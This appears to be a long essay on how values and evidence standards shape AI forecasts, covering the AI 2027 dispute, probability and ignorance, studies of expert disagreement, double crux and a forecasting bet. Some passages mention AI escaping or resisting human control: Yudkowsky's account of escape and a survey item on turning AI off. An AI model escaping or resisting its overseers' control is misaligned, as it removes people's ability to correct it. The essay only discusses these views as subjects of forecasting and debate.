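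AI forecasters have the same problem with simplicity. A steady trend is simpler than the AI Futures Model, but the AI Futures Model has more scope. Even forecasters who share the same criteria may not be able to agree on a ranking. Suppose three models rank A, B, C on accuracy, B, C, A on simplicity, and C, A, B on scope. A then beats B on two of the three criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* discusses an argument by Okasha that this problem is general, and that no method meeting certain desirable conditions can combine such rankings into one. Forecasters can avoid the problem if they can say how much better one model is than another on each criterion, but they then have to decide how much accuracy they would give up for a simpler model.

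In *Model Evaluation* (2020), Wendy Parker makes the problem more manageable by asking what the model is for. She considers a model good enough for a purpose if a certain kind of user, using it in a certain way and in certain circumstances, is very likely to achieve that purpose. The same model can therefore be good enough for one purpose but not for another. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how climate scientists gave some recent climate models less weight, or left them out, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

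This turns part of a modelling standard into a question of fact. If a company is deciding whether to sign a ten-year lease, someone can work out whether a two-year error would change the decision. The value judgement is then visible in the choice of purpose. Parker also suggests that when a model can't support precise predictions, evaluators should ask whether it can at least show what is possible. The AI 2027 model may meet that lower standard, since its makers mainly wanted to show that 2027 was plausible.

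A published forecast, though, has many readers with different purposes. Wallis (2026) argues in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* that fitness for purpose can stop being a useful test when the people who produce data aren't the people who use them. The same is true of a published forecast. Its makers don't know how each reader will use it, just as Jeffrey's scientist doesn't know whether the vaccine is for a child or a monkey.

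### Hedging and what it costs

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) argues that scientists can avoid all these value judgements by being more careful about what they claim. They can report the result from each curve instead of choosing one, give a range, or state a result that depends on an assumption, such as "if there is no threshold, this dose is unsafe". Betz's model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's guidance to its authors, which distinguishes six states of knowledge. Authors give a full probability distribution only when they know enough to support one. When they know less, they give a range or just an order of magnitude, and when they know very little, they say so.

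Douglas objected that a statement of uncertainty can also be wrong, so someone still has to judge whether it is accurate enough. Betz replies that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as certain as the claim that coal burns. The weakened claim could still be wrong, but no sensible official worries about that kind of doubt.

Betz is right that such claims exist, but they often don't help with a decision. Mara could report a 10% chance if growth is steady and 40% if it is superexponential, and decline to say which is more likely. Joel's threshold of 20% lies between the two, so he has to judge how likely each kind of growth is, though he probably knows less about the curves than she does. Betz says that officials can still use possibilities without probabilities by planning for the worst case, but that is itself a choice about how much risk to accept.

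Officials may also want answers in a form that forces forecasters to make a value judgement. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion partly by examining how advisers have to report their results. Suppose a ministry wants every risk marked either "likely" or "unlikely". A forecaster who believes the chance is 50% has to round it up or down, and the safer direction depends on which error is worse. Betz concedes that scientists may lack the time or ability to find every uncertainty, and says value-free reporting is an ideal to approach. Stamenkovic (2023), in *Straightening the ‘Value-Laden Turn’*, similarly argues that scientists should minimise the influence of outside values when they accept or reject claims, rather than try to exclude it.

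Forecasters can make progress by hedging only some claims. *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* supports hedging where a claim depends on standards of evaluation that aren't widely shared. An AI forecast would then give separate results for the two disputed growth curves, but not for every minor input. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) did something similar in a survey from May and June 2026. For many questions, it asked forecasters to assume a particular pace of AI progress, which helps to separate their views on how fast AI will improve from their views on how dangerous fast improvement would be.

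### Is a single probability the wrong way to express ignorance?

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability suits randomness but not ignorance. Suppose someone has seen only three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. Based on those sides alone, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. But only one of the six sides is known to have a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is due to ignorance.

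Lohn suggests describing an expert's view of AI catastrophe with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that it will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). He calculates the probability as *C*/(*C* + *N*), which leaves out ignorance. In one study, a sceptical group gave a 0.1% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a concerned group gave 25%. Lohn shows that the two groups could still have the same Belief in catastrophe, as in the table. The last column instead calculates the probability by dividing the ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe.

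| Group | *C* | *N* | *I* | Probability as *C*/(*C* + *N*) | Probability as *C* + *I*/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | About 25% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | About 50% |

The groups differ by a factor of 250 under Lohn's rule and by a factor of two under the other rule. Nobody asked the real groups how ignorant they felt, so these numbers are only a possibility. But they show that a probability can depend mostly on how a person handles ignorance, which readers can't tell from the probability alone.

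Lohn's numbers have a similar weakness. If one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and 85% certain of none, and another is 20% certain of catastrophe and 80% certain of none, one standard rule for combining their views gives a Plausibility of 4%, and another gives 32%. Lohn acknowledges this problem. He advises officials to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

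The usual reply to proposals like this is that decisions imply a probability anyway. Lifland made the same point about law school. If a government thinks a miss would be 20 times as bad as a false alarm and still does nothing, it is acting as if the probability were below 4.8%, even if it says it doesn't know the probability. The same applies to rules that seem to avoid probabilities, such as minimax, which is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. Jeffrey cites a proof by the statistician Abraham Wald that, under weak conditions, following minimax amounts to assuming the least favourable probabilities.

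This reply is correct, but a decision shows only which side of a threshold the probability is on. If a ticket pays $1 when the half-seen die shows a star, a cautious person might buy it only below 17 cents and sell it only above 67 cents. They would then refuse to trade at 40 cents and at 50 cents. No single probability explains both refusals, and they don't seem foolish. Someone facing a possible catastrophe can't refuse to bet, because doing nothing is also a bet, but they only have to judge whether the probability is above their threshold.

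Ignorance also matters when there is time to learn more. A 25% chance based on a century of records will barely change next year, while a 25% chance based on very little evidence could fall to 2% or rise to 70%. Research is much more useful in the second case, even though the best action today is the same in both. Lohn's extra questions are useful for this reason, and forecasters can answer them and still give a single number.

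### Can evidence settle what counts as good evidence?

As in the AI 2027 dispute, many modelling standards rest on factual claims about what makes forecasts accurate, so forecasters' scores could strengthen or weaken the case for those standards. Kuhn himself thought accuracy came closest to being a decisive criterion for choosing between theories, because scientists are especially unwilling to give up the ability to predict and explain.

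Scoring forecasts also requires a standard. Suppose Mara and Joel each forecast ten events, one of which happens. Mara gives every event a 20% chance, and Joel gives every event 1%. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower is better, so Joel is slightly ahead with 0.098 to Mara's 0.100. The logarithmic score is the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is again better, but Mara is now clearly ahead with 0.36 to Joel's 0.47. Both scores reward people for reporting what they believe, but the logarithmic score penalises confident mistakes much more. Anyone choosing between them has to decide how bad such mistakes are.

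A good record may also not carry over to new conditions. Parker gives the example of a model of how radioactive material would spread after an accident at a particular reactor. Rather than wait for an accident, scientists might test the model on other materials in other places. If the land there is flatter, success gives only weak support for the model's predictions in the hills around the reactor. Similarly, a forecaster's record from before AI does most of the research gives only weak support for their forecasts about the period after it does.

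Some standards for forecasts don't depend on accuracy. Readers may want forecasters to say which numbers they guessed because they value honesty, and they would still want this if the guesses turned out to be excellent. For the worst outcomes, there is also no record to check forecasts against. Lohn hopes there will continue to be too few AI catastrophes for anyone to find out whether his measures or ordinary probabilities are more accurate.

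## How much of the wider disagreement about AI is about values?

Values can influence a forecast in many ways, but this doesn't show how often people disagree because of them. Koçak and colleagues tried to measure this in public arguments about AI. In the September 2026 version of their study, they conclude that arguments about extinction and jobs are mostly about what will happen and what causes what, while values matter more in arguments about AI companions. The result is hard to apply to disputes about forecasting models because the study has no separate category for modelling standards.

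### How the study counts disagreements

The researchers used the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a series of long interviews that often cover AI. They took episodes 1 to 493, released between April 2018 and March 2026, except for two they couldn't obtain. Language models summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then split the summaries into 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind them. Two models did each step independently, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision.

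The models also filled in premises that a guest hadn't stated but that the argument needed. About three-quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one of these premises. Guests left 42.5% of their evaluative premises unstated, compared with 4.9% of their forecasts.

Next, the models paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one on the same topic. This gave 9,182 pairs for existential risk, which here mostly means the risk that AI wipes out humanity. The two guests in a pair may never have spoken to each other. If one person couldn't consistently hold both conclusions, the models searched for divergences, which are points where the two arguments make incompatible claims about the same thing. A root divergence is one that would remain if the two guests resolved the others.

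For example, the models compared the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks the risks are manageable, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superhuman AI. They found seven divergences, three of them roots:

- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up (a forecast)
- whether well-behaved AIs could stop rogue ones (a causal claim)
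- whether the past success of countermeasures against new technologies tells us anything about a disaster that leaves no second chance (a factual claim).

The other four depended on the forecast. In one, LeCun compared making AI safe to improving jet engines, and Yampolskiy compared it to building a perpetual motion machine.

Two doctoral students extracted the arguments from 30 of the summaries by hand and then reviewed the models' versions. They accepted 196 of 200 without reservation. The study reports no similar human check of how the models labelled the divergences. When both models found the same divergence about existential risk, they gave it the same label 85% of the time.

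### What the guests disagreed about

If divergences arose at random, a kind of claim that made up 30% of the premises would also make up about 30% of the roots. The table gives each kind's share of the roots, with its share of the premises in brackets. An asterisk marks a difference that isn't statistically significant.

| Kind of claim | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
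| Causal claim | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%)* |
| Present fact | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Evaluation | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.6%)* |
| Definition | 4.0% (5.5%)* | 0.2% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%)* |

Guests talked about present facts more than anything else but seldom disagreed about them. The method may explain part of this, because two claims can conflict only if they are about the same thing. LeCun's claims about jet engines can't contradict Yampolskiy's claims about software bugs, but their forecasts can conflict because they are about the same future.

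In the argument about jobs, nearly half the root disagreements were forecasts, often about whether AI will create new jobs to replace the old ones, as earlier technologies did. Some pairs still disagreed about values. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect automation to eliminate jobs. Two of their four root disagreements are causal, including whether the gains will spread widely without deliberate policy. The other two are evaluative, including whether a change that helps people on average but harms many of them calls for urgent action.

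The study's clearest clash of values is in the argument about relationships. Eugenia Kuyda, who makes an AI companion, said that 80% of conversations with it make users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute the figure, but he values human company more and thinks replacing it with AI is undesirable. All three of their divergences are evaluative. Across the whole topic, however, evaluations were only slightly more common among the roots than among the premises, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The study had only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions to compare, and about a quarter of the pairs contradicted each other, compared with 82% for existential risk.

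The low figure for values in the argument about existential risk also depends on how the models picked out roots. Evaluations make up 11.1% of root divergences but 16.1% of all divergences, which is almost exactly their share of the premises. Koçak and colleagues write that their conclusions hold for all divergences as well as for roots, but their supplementary table shows that this one doesn't. The share is lower among roots because the models classified many divergences over values as consequences of other divergences. That may be right, since people who expect different things from AI will often judge it differently.

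Even a correct count wouldn't show how much each disagreement matters. A root divergence isn't necessarily a crux, because two people could resolve it without either changing their conclusion. Suppose that Mara and Joel, who share a forecast but disagree about how bad a missed danger would be, also disagree about nine details of the chip industry, none of which would change the forecast. Only one of their ten disagreements is then about values, but it fully explains why she would sound the alarm and he wouldn't.

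### Which value disagreements the count can miss

Koçak and colleagues expect the objection that people often leave their values unstated, so an analysis of their words would count silence as agreement. They reply that the models recover unstated evaluations and include them in the comparison. They add that opposed forecasters who worked together for months, which gave unstated values time to surface, also differed mainly in their forecasts and causal beliefs.

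The first defence is only partly convincing, because the models add the premises an argument needs to make sense, and these may not include the values that matter to the speaker. According to Koçak and colleagues, LeCun and Yampolskiy don't disagree about values, since both regard extinction as unacceptable. Both surely do, but neither extracted argument contains an evaluative premise, stated or unstated. Yampolskiy calls the problem effectively unsolvable because nobody can guarantee safety permanently, while LeCun points out that engineers made jet engines safe through decades of adjustments, without starting from a general principle of safety. The models classed this clash as causal, but the two may also disagree about how much safety is enough. Someone could agree with Yampolskiy that a guarantee is impossible and still find the remaining risk acceptable.

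The method also leaves out most disputes about priorities. Its rules exclude differences of emphasis and require a divergence to concern a claim that both people address. In one pair, the economist Paul Krugman concludes that today's automation is no different in kind from earlier shifts, while the AI researcher Andrew Ng concludes that talk of controlling superhuman AI distracts from immediate problems such as job losses. The models marked these conclusions as incompatible but then found no divergence, because only Ng's argument was about which problems deserve attention.

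Much of the split between AI safety and AI ethics researchers is over priorities. Safety researchers have tended to work on technical reliability and long-term catastrophe, while ethics researchers have concentrated on fairness, accountability and present harms. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) finds that both groups want AI to follow human values but differ in their methods, intellectual origins and institutions. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes their debates as circling around "divergent values, benchmarks, and epistemic frames" (roughly, views of what counts as knowledge). That description is an impression rather than a measurement, but the podcast study can't refute it, because a count that excludes differences of emphasis would miss much of what the two groups argue about.

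### Do the results apply to forecasting models?

Podcast guests mostly argue about where AI is heading, and seldom about a model's equations or inputs. The study's five categories don't cover programming errors like the one in the AI 2027 timelines model. Comparing people who never spoke is also a poor way to predict what they would disagree about after a conversation. For example, titotal and the AI Futures Project disagreed about much less by the end of their exchange. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that a real exchange can remove some divergences and create others.

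A bigger problem is that the study defines an "evaluative" premise as one about what is good or desirable, so a modelling standard, such as how much evidence a curve needs, could end up under almost any label. For example, the investor Marc Andreessen argues that claims about AI destroying humanity are unfounded speculation because nobody can test them, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of this danger, describes step by step how an AI might escape human control. The models identified two roots of the disagreement, one labelled factual (whether such arguments have testable content) and one labelled causal (whether they contradict themselves). Koçak and colleagues comment that this is partly a dispute about what kind of claim counts as evidence.

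The researchers classified some similar cases differently. When the models produced a label outside the five categories, the researchers chose the type by hand, and they counted a dispute as evaluative if it was about whether evidence or methods justify a belief. One such dispute was about whether anyone can validly assign a probability to a catastrophe of this kind. But they classified only 31 of the 21,524 divergences by hand, and they didn't check the rest for disputes about evidence that the models had labelled as factual or causal. They concede that their scheme doesn't separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what justifies a belief.

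Such disputes do occur in the podcasts. When the researchers grouped the arguments about existential risk by theme, they placed 19 optimistic and 13 pessimistic arguments under whether precaution is premature or overdue, a theme they describe as partly a matter of "different evidentiary standards". So the 11.1% figure may be a fair estimate of how often guests disagree about what is desirable, but not of how often they disagree about standards of evidence, which is largely what the AI 2027 dispute was about.

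### What other studies find

Other recent work also traces much of the disagreement to beliefs about how the world works, though partly because of how the researchers set up the question. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted and people revised, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) identify three cruxes: whether scaling up current methods is enough to reach human-level AI, how quickly AI will spread through the economy, and how fast it will improve once it helps with research. But they define a crux as an empirical question, and this excludes values. They treat values as something decision-makers add after they receive a forecast, much as Jeffrey did.

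Their report is more informative about definitions. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Two people using these different definitions could therefore give dates 69 years apart without disagreeing. Even so, Sarma and colleagues say that people who have similar training, work in the same organisation and have the same data often reach very different conclusions.

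Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used a survey to separate two kinds of factual disagreement, one about how fast AI will progress and the other about how that progress would affect the economy. They asked economists, AI specialists, forecasters with excellent records and the general public how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030, and what the American economy would look like in each case. A person's overall forecast should be the average of their economic forecasts for the three cases, weighted by how likely they think each case is.

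Suppose Mara and Joel both give rapid AI progress a 30% chance and expect 2% economic growth without it. With rapid progress, Mara expects 8% growth and Joel expects 3%. Her overall forecast is 3.8% and his is 2.3%, because they disagree about how much rapid progress would raise growth. Even if Joel doubled the probability he gives rapid progress to 60%, his forecast would rise only to 2.6%.

This is roughly what Karger and colleagues found among the experts. Disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from differing beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI, and less from beliefs about how soon it will arrive. Assuming rapid AI progress, the economists' combined forecasts for the share of adults working or looking for work in 2050 ranged from about 45% to 65%, even excluding the most extreme tenth at each end.

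This result seems to conflict with the podcast study, where forecasts were the largest source of disagreement about jobs, because the two studies sort claims differently. Koçak and colleagues count "AI will create new jobs" as a forecast, while Karger and colleagues count it as a belief about economic effects. Neither result suggests that people argue about jobs mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

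Karger and colleagues' breakdown can't show how much values matter, because it covers only forecasts. They asked about policies separately. Among economists, 13.7% supported a government job guarantee and 71.8% supported retraining for workers, while the public favoured both kinds of measure. The disagreement over a job guarantee could come from values or from beliefs about what it would do. The survey is well designed for finding out which, because respondents also predicted each policy's effect on growth and on the number of people in the labour force.

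An individual's values and factual beliefs tend to go together. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. Of these, 77% said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which is a judgement about what people ought to do. Yet 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth held both views.

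Field also asked when humanity should build AI that is better at science than the best human scientists. Agreement that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" averaged 3.4 on a five-point scale among those who wanted such AI soon, and 1.8 among those who thought it should never be built. A single survey can't show whether people want the AI sooner because they think they could switch it off, or find the off switch more believable because they want the AI.

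Field suggests a third explanation, that many sceptics don't know the research on AI safety. The survey asked about the term "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people. Of the respondents who knew it, 15% agreed with the statement about turning AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But only about a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Respondents also read a short passage, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and their views hardly changed. The warnings would probably have had more effect if unfamiliarity were the main cause of the disagreement, although one short passage is a weak test.

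## How does double crux work, and where does it fail?

Double crux is a conversation method for finding which differences between two people would change either person's mind if settled. Comparing their published arguments shows where they differ, but not which differences would have this effect. The two people look for one claim that is a crux for both, so that settling it either way would change one person's mind. The method comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning.

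### The steps

CFAR's example is whether middle-school pupils should wear uniforms. Suppose Mara thinks they should, because uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes. She would stop supporting uniforms if she learned that they didn't have this effect. Joel opposes uniforms and thinks they don't have this effect, but he would support them if they did. The claim about clothes is a double crux because settling it would change either Mara's mind or Joel's.

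Mara's crux is "if not *B*, then not *A*", where *A* is the view that pupils should wear uniforms and *B* is the claim about clothes. Joel's is "if *B*, then *A*". Once each accepts the other's conditional, they agree about how *A* depends on *B* and disagree only about *B*. In the CFAR handbook chapter *Double Crux*, Duncan Sabien counts reaching this point as success even if they never find out whether *B* is true.

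CFAR lists four preconditions for double crux. Each person has to be able to think they might be the one who is wrong. Each has to assume that the other has reasons for their belief and isn't simply stupid or malicious. Both have to accept that a well-defined question has a true answer, even if nobody can find it. They also have to be curious, if only about how the other person sees the world. When only one of them knows the method, that person should sincerely ask "What do you see that I don't?", because people can tell when someone is faking.

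The two people then pick a disagreement, which can be as small as one of them thinking something 60% likely and the other 90%. They make it concrete by defining their terms and choosing a test case. For example, "Should you be more outgoing?" becomes "Should you have said hello to Steve in the office yesterday?" Each writes down their own cruxes before hearing the other's, and they compare lists. If the lists share nothing, they look for a shared crux by telling each other what would change their minds. When they find a candidate, each imagines being wrong about it and checks whether they would really change their mind about the original disagreement. Often they wouldn't, which means they have another reason they haven't mentioned. They then repeat the process with *B* as the new disagreement, until they reach something they can look up or test.

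Defining terms can end a disagreement before the search for cruxes begins. Sabien retells a story about Sherman Kent, who worked at the CIA in the 1950s. Kent's analysts had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report, but he found that they meant probabilities ranging from 20% to 80%.

### A reconstruction: should time horizons grow superexponentially?

titotal and the AI Futures Project argued in writing and never tried double crux. This reconstruction uses what each side published to work out how they might have applied it to the shape of the time-horizon curve.

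The two sides would start by making the question concrete. Both already accept that horizons will grow superexponentially from year to year if AI speeds up research. The AI Futures Project makes the stronger claim that each doubling of the horizon takes a smaller increase in effective compute than the one before.

They would also have to define "horizon". The group argues that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and that because steady doubling never reaches infinity, the doublings must get easier at some point. titotal answered that an infinite horizon, taken literally, means doing a task that would take a person infinite time. He thinks people could accomplish a lot in an unimaginably long but finite time, so he finds it unreasonable to expect horizons to shoot up to infinity.

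The two sides define the length of a task differently. If length means intrinsic difficulty, such as the number of steps, then some tasks will be too hard for any AI and no horizon is infinite. But METR measures a task by how long it takes people, so an infinite horizon only means that no task people can do is long enough to push the AI's success rate below 80%. Computers already have an infinite horizon at multiplication in this sense, because nobody could multiply by hand the numbers that are too long for any computer.

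The definition answers titotal's objection to infinity but leaves open the factual question of whether a very capable AI's success rate stays above 80% or keeps falling as tasks get longer. The AI 2027 forecasters raised this doubt themselves, in a passage that titotal quotes. METR grades an AI on whether it succeeds, not on whether it does better than people, and people also succeed less often at longer tasks. The forecasters now think the success rate would probably level off above 80% or even rise, though they take the alternative seriously.

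One of its arguments imagines programmers who work 100 times as fast as normal. In the time that an ordinary programmer needs for one attempt, they can make 100. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

$$1-(1-q)^{100}$$

This is above 80% whenever *q* is above about 1.6%, so the fast programmers would usually succeed even at tasks that ordinary programmers almost always fail. But the calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the programmers can tell when one has worked. In a project that takes years, all 100 attempts could fail for the same reason, such as misunderstanding what the customers want.

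Even if titotal accepted all of this, he could still reject the forecast, because growth might stay steady for a long time and speed up only near the end. And the AI Futures Project might keep its forecast even if it were wrong about infinity, since it thinks reaching an enormous finite horizon could also require superexponential growth. So infinity probably isn't a crux for either side, although both wrote about it at length.

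The group's argument about long-task skills is a better candidate. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialised knowledge, which varies from task to task, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes skill at planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes, which is similar in all long projects. An AI that improves at these skills should therefore get better at many long tasks at once. In 2025 the forecasters guessed that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. titotal confirmed that this matches their curve, since each gap is about six doublings and six successive 10% cuts nearly halve the difficulty.

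He doubts the guess because there are far more tutorials and worked examples for short tasks than for long ones, and today's AI depends on huge numbers of examples. He thinks an amateur could do a week's job by following tutorials and copying code, but a year's job takes someone with years of experience. He says that the forecasters should have looked for a way to measure the difference, and that he has never worked in an AI lab.

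A possible double crux is whether getting AI from one-week to one-year tasks will take a smaller increase in effective compute than getting it from one-hour to one-week tasks. If it does, titotal will have the kind of measurement he asked for; otherwise, the AI Futures Project will lose its main reason to expect superexponential growth soon. Only the two sides could confirm that the answer would change their minds. They couldn't have tested this when the AI Futures Project replied to titotal in late 2025, because METR's longest tasks took people about 30 hours.

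CFAR advises repeating the process at this point. The two sides could ask whether an AI trained on long projects in one field also gets better at long projects in fields where it has seen few examples. If it does, the shortage of examples matters much less than titotal thinks. An AI company could test this without waiting for year-long tasks.

### What if there is no single crux?

Lewis (2017), in *Contra double crux*, objects that double cruxes are rare on questions where reasonable people differ, because most beliefs on such questions depend on many considerations. For example, suppose Mara and Joel both start with even odds that AI will automate programming by 2029, then weigh the same eight independent pieces of evidence. Mara thinks each one multiplies the odds by 1.5, and Joel thinks each one divides them by 1.5. She ends up at 96% and he at 4%. If Joel persuades her that he is right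 about one of the eight, she only comes down to 92%. He has to persuade her about four to get her to 50%.

CFAR allows for this by advising people who each have something like eight partial cruxes, any five of which would be enough to change their minds, to say so and carry on in whatever way seems best. The advice is sensible, but following it leads to an ordinary discussion of eight topics instead of double crux.

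An instructor who had spent a year developing the method for CFAR gave a better reply: many considerations often depend on one that nobody has mentioned. Someone may have a dozen reasons to think that falling objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared, but all of them become irrelevant if that person turns out to be on the Moon. Similarly, a dozen impressive benchmark results provide little evidence for a forecast if the answers had leaked into the training data.

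The instructor also described a real argument about open borders. One person was astonished that the other expected hardly any extra immigration, and they settled the point with published statistics and a rough calculation. But the instructor thought the method worked best when people with similar goals disagree about what to do, which doesn't describe most disputes about AI forecasts.

A claim can also be a crux for only one of the two people. Lewis had a bet with the researcher Carl Shulman about whether MIRI, an AI safety organisation, was doing good research. Lewis expected to change his mind if he lost, but thought Shulman might reasonably keep a favourable view of MIRI after losing.

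Lewis prefers a method he has seen good philosophers use. Each person names the considerations that most affect their confidence. They rank these by how much they disagree about each one and how much changing their mind about it would shift their confidence. They then discuss them in that order, moving on when a topic stops being productive. No consideration has to be a crux for both people. This suits forecasting better than a strict search for double cruxes, because a forecaster who moves from 90% to 70% has learned something even if they haven't changed sides.

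### Is it the method or the goodwill?

Lewis also suspects that most of double crux's benefit comes from its preconditions. Two people who are humble, curious and fair to each other would probably have a good conversation with any method, and he thinks double crux adds nothing further.

The available evidence can't show whether he is right. CFAR's defenders cited several hundred reported successes. Lewis asked whether these were people who had found the method helpful or disagreements it had resolved. Another critic pointed out that many intelligent people also say homeopathy works. The instructor had seen double crux resolve disagreements completely, but mostly among CFAR's staff. The instructor also believed most of its value came from using parts of it in normal conversation, such as asking yourself what would change your mind. Readers of both accounts kept asking for public examples of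 real disagreements it had resolved, but mostly got invented ones.

Sabien writes in his chapter that double crux "has yet to receive formal study". A trial wouldn't be difficult to design. Researchers could randomly assign pairs of people who disagree to use double crux, to use Lewis's method, or just to be curious and fair, and then compare how far each pair's views moved. They could also count how often people find a double crux. Sabien said in reply to Lewis that he would value the method highly if people could find one in 40–70% of disagreements.

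Double crux also works poorly when the participants know too little about the subject, however much goodwill they have. In a comment on Sabien's chapter, a reader described people with no medical training who used it to discuss a question much like whether a surgeon was operating correctly. They searched their own beliefs for a crux when they needed a textbook. Lewis likewise thinks reading about a subject is surprisingly often better than discussing it.

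### When the crux isn't a fact

CFAR tells people to talk about what they could observe rather than what is good or bad. This helps when an evaluative disagreement depends on a factual question, as with school uniforms. It can backfire when people's values really differ. One critic gave the example of two people arguing about smacking children. They might agree to let a study of the children's later earnings decide it, which would give them a checkable claim that has little to do with why they disagree.

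Mara and Joel could make the same mistake by spending a day on whether the probability of a dangerous AI by 2029 is 10% or 12%. Both numbers are above her threshold for sounding the alarm and below his, so choosing between them wouldn't change what either would do. Their evaluative crux is how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. Double crux can still help them find it, but only if they don't replace it with something easier to measure.

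Different standards of evidence cause similar trouble. CFAR's preconditions require both people to believe there is a true answer, but not to agree on how to find it. titotal wants data or strong conceptual support, while the AI Futures Project is willing to rely on a rougher argument. If they each listed what would change their minds, titotal's list might be mostly measurements and the group's mostly arguments.

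### Betting on the answer

A bet also forces people to put a disagreement into checkable form, but they don't have to find out why they disagree. They only need an event to which they give different probabilities, and rules for deciding whether it happened.

In November 2021 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how suddenly AI would take off, in a series of discussions including Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky (2021). Christiano expected a more gradual takeoff, but they had trouble finding anything to bet on. Christiano thought it more likely than Yudkowsky did that the world economy would double within some four-year period before the world ended. But Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet until the end was close, when the winnings wouldn't be much use.

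Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly six-problem contest for school students. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records the terms. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least 16% for gold, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

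Given these probabilities, a gold medal would favour Yudkowsky by 16 to 8, or two to one, which is one bit of evidence. No gold medal would favour Christiano by 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to one. After a gold medal, an observer who had trusted the two men equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Christiano at first described this as the natural way to update, but then said it would be reasonable not to update much, because neither had thought carefully about the question.

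Yudkowsky won the bet. In July 2025, OpenAI's experimental system solved five of the six problems under the contestants' time limits and without the internet. Scientific American reported that it scored 35 out of 42 points, the minimum for gold. Google DeepMind's system got the same score. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), the Olympiad certified Google's result, while OpenAI hadn't entered and tested its system separately. A public prediction market on the bet resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result.

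Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. But he had also said the bet had little to do with much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky. Christiano expects smooth progress in crowded fields, but few people had invested in getting AI to prove theorems, and there was hardly any trend to extend.

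The result also depended on which problems came up. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. In the comments under Christiano's post, a former silver medallist had warned that with a set of problems like that of 2015, a specialised AI could score 35 points without coming close to solving the hardest one. Christiano's more confident prediction was that AI would fail to solve the hardest problems, and the 2025 contest didn't refute it.

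Christiano and Yudkowsky had both thought a gold medal unlikely. The prediction market had stood at 58% before one trader pushed it down to 40%, and either figure was a better forecast than theirs. Their odds were so close together that an observer who started by trusting both equally would need to see Yudkowsky win seven such bets in a row, or Christiano about 50, to be 99% sure whom to trust. Christiano wanted a larger set of bets for this reason. One commenter said they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were". The bet produced a written prediction and a clear loser, which double crux often doesn't, but it didn't explain why the loser was wrong.

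### The 2023 timelines dialogue

*AI Timelines* records a three-hour written discussion from 2023 that came closer to double crux, because its host kept asking what would change each person's mind. Ajeya Cotra, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, began with the question of when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people did entirely remotely at the time. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 4 years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40.

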